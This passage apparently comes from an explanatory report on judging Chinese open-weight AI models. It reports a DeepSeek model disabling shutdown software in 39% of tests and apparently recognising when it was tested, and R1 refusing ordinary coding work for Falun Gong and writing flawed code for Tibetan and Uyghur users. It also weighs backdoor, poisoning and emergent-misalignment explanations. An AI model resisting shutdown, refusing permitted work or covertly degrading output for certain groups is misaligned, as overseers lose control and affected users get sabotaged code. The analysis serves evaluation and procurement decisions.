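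- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. The model resisted attacks tailored to it better than other open-weight models did, but less well than closed US models. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved writing working attacks.
- CAISI and its British counterpart tested only the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. They published this before Moonshot was due to release the weights.

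In its first review, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). It did the same with GLM-5.2, but had to query the OpenAI and Anthropic models through an API. Because CAISI ran the weights itself, the supplier couldn't filter the answers or substitute another model. But the findings NIST lists for all these models concern behaviour, capability or cost, and none comes from analysing the weights, searching for a trigger or comparing a model with its base.

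In the GLM-5.2 review, CAISI ran its security tests on US models with their developers' extra filters switched on, and on Chinese models without any extra filters. The results are useful for a company choosing between a US service and a model it will host itself, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from the weights.

The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing group, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash through the company's public API in October 2026. When warned of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when instructed to allow shutdown. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use.

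### Insecure code for politically sensitive groups

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a fault that appears when coding and political content are combined, so separate tests of coding and political bias would probably miss it. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and gave each one to R1 with 121 versions of an opening instruction. Most versions included an irrelevant detail about whom the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent each of the resulting 6,050 prompts five times, for 30,250 answers per model, and had another language model rate the security of the code.

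With the plain instruction, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the instruction mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe flaws. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight more flawed answers in every hundred.

That figure is weak evidence on its own. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so the two rates correspond to about 48 and 68 flawed ones. If the added words had no effect and the answers were independent, about two of the 120 comparisons with the plain instruction would show a rise this large by chance. The overall pattern is more convincing, because CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. However, it gives no combined rates for these terms and no rates for the Western models given the same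 terms. It also doesn't say whether the model that rated the code could see the political terms, which might have influenced its ratings. In 85 answers that a person had also rated, that model identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community group. The site they describe had a working sign-up form but no real login check, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Every time they repeated the test, the site had severe flaws, while sites for a football fan club had milder ones. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while the Western models almost never refused. It sometimes wrote a full plan for the code before refusing. CrowdStrike was running the raw weights, so these refusals could not have come from a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

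CrowdStrike's warning about AI coding tools may help it sell its security products. Other reports of a similar effect aren't necessarily independent evidence. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), for instance, describes an experiment by CrowdStrike itself, reported two months earlier.

### Backdoor, political training or accident

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with negative qualities. This association could then have unintentionally affected its code. Researchers call such a side effect emergent misalignment, meaning that training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour makes it behave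 badly elsewhere.

The same pattern could come from a deliberately planted backdoor. It could also come from ordinary web text, if pages about Tibet or the Uyghurs happen to contain worse code or more hostile language. In that case, the fault would resemble what TrojAI's testers call a natural trojan.

The published results fit a backdoor rather poorly. Nearly three-quarters of the answers for the Tibetan control system had no severe flaw, whereas backdoors planted in experiments often work almost every time. One flawed program that CrowdStrike shows was not valid code, so it would have been little use to an attacker. But an attacker who feared discovery might prefer a small effect that looks like carelessness.

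How much this should change anyone's mind depends on what they believed before. Leaving accidents aside, the odds of a backdoor rather than political training become

new odds = old odds × Pr(results if backdoor) ÷ Pr(results if political training)

Suppose the results are half as likely under a backdoor. A reviewer who began with odds of 1 to 9 ends at 1 to 18, or about a 5% chance of a backdoor. One who distrusted DeepSeek enough to begin at even odds ends at 1 to 2, or 33%. They agree about the experiment and still disagree about the supplier, so they need evidence that is much more likely under one explanation than the others:

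| Evidence | What it would suggest | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples that pair political terms with flawed code | A backdoor, especially if the flaws are easy to exploit | No |
| The same rise for obscure places with no political significance, or in Western models | An accident | CrowdStrike tested Western models but gives no rates with the added terms |
| No rise in DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1 | A cause in later training, deliberate or not | The weights are, so others can test it |
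| Code quality recovers when researchers suppress R1's refusals | Political training | The weights are, so others can test it |
| DeepSeek's instructions to the people who wrote or rated training examples | Could identify the intention directly | No |

The fourth test is feasible in principle. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic altered GLM-5.3 to weaken its refusals and that the model still performed most normal tasks. If weakening R1's refusals in the same way brought the rate of flawed code for Tibet back to 19%, the flaws and the refusals would probably share a cause.

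The most likely explanation seems to be that political training had an unintended side effect, because R1 is also unusually reluctant to help some of the same groups. A Tibetan organisation should avoid using R1 to write code whatever the cause. The cause matters more to other users, since if someone planted a backdoor, they may have planted others with different triggers.

### What a buyer can check

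Anyone can download R1, so a buyer can inspect it much more closely than a closed American model. The buyer can control the entire input, read the reasoning that precedes a refusal, and compare R1 with V3-Base.

The best-tested inspection tools are not ready for a model as large as R1. It has 48 times as many weights as the largest model on which Microsoft tested its trigger scanner, and TrojAI's models were even smaller. A hospital could download R1's weights but would struggle to do much with them beyond running behaviour tests, which it could also run on a closed model.

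The training data is mostly hidden in both cases. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3-Base on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text written by other models in the final phase of pretraining. DeepSeek also says that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Nobody can search this description of the sources for planted documents.

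Published safety tests are rare too. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found specific safety results for only 31 of 857 releases by nine Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. Nine of those releases had results by launch day. SemiAnalysis stresses that the companies may have run tests without publishing them.

A closed American model has advantages that don't depend on inspection. An American hospital can sue an American supplier, and US authorities can compel the supplier to produce records. If CrowdStrike's finding had been about an American company's model, investigators could have demanded the training examples.

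### Government restrictions and their reasons

South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025 over concerns about data collection and leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The US Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and several states also restricted it. In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered all federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove any they had. The order became public in October and does not bind private companies or individuals.

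IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) sets out DHS's reasons. DeepSeek has servers in China, where the law gives the government extensive access to private companies' systems. Its services collect personal details, and prompts from federal staff could reveal sensitive information. DHS also cited serious vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app and said that the models might contain malware. According to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, it also warned of inaccurate, biased or harmful output. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that parallel orders from the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence give no reasons.

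Most of these reasons concern DeepSeek's app and servers. An agency that ran the downloaded weights on an isolated computer would send nothing to China. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* adds that some of the privacy concerns could apply equally to American models. Yet the civilian order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models, wherever they run. The reasons for banning those products are mainly possible malware and bad output, which are the risks that inspection addresses.

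Enforcing the order requires evidence of where a model came from. According to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), many federal contractors must look for DeepSeek technology in what they supply or use for the government, including subcontractors' products, and report any they find within three business days. If a supplier has renamed a DeepSeek model, the contractor may have to compare its weights with those of DeepSeek's models to identify it.

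### Judging the model or the supplier

People who want to judge models by evidence can point to GLM-5.2, which resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's earlier models, although its maker is also Chinese and is on a US trade blacklist. A rule based on the developer's nationality would treat these models alike. It also wouldn't protect against an outsider who plants 250 documents on the web, since an American developer might collect them too.

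It is also hard to define which models a supplier rule should cover. CrowdStrike tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers, and it often showed even stronger biases than R1. Another company could train an American model on R1's answers in the same way. A ban on DeepSeek's weights alone would not cover that model, though it might acquire the same biases.

One reason to judge a model by its supplier is that behaviour tests would provide little reassurance against a backdoor planted on a government's orders. A government hostile to the buyer could order a company to plant one, give it time to test it against every published detector, and forbid it to tell anyone. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei, which American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to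 fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. The committee argues that AI models could be harder to remove, because companies adapt and rename them. It wants to bar all Chinese models from federal systems and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

An intelligence agency should probably decide whether to use a DeepSeek model based on the supplier's circumstances, because China has a motive to sabotage the agency's systems and legal power over the company. Testing is better suited to faults that nobody is trying to hide, such as weak resistance to hijacking, which can change from one release to the next. If Northfield had built Ward Notes on a DeepSeek model, the hospital could run it without an internet connection, which would remove most of the risk to patients' data. The hospital would still need to test for bad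 medical advice, whichever company had made the model.
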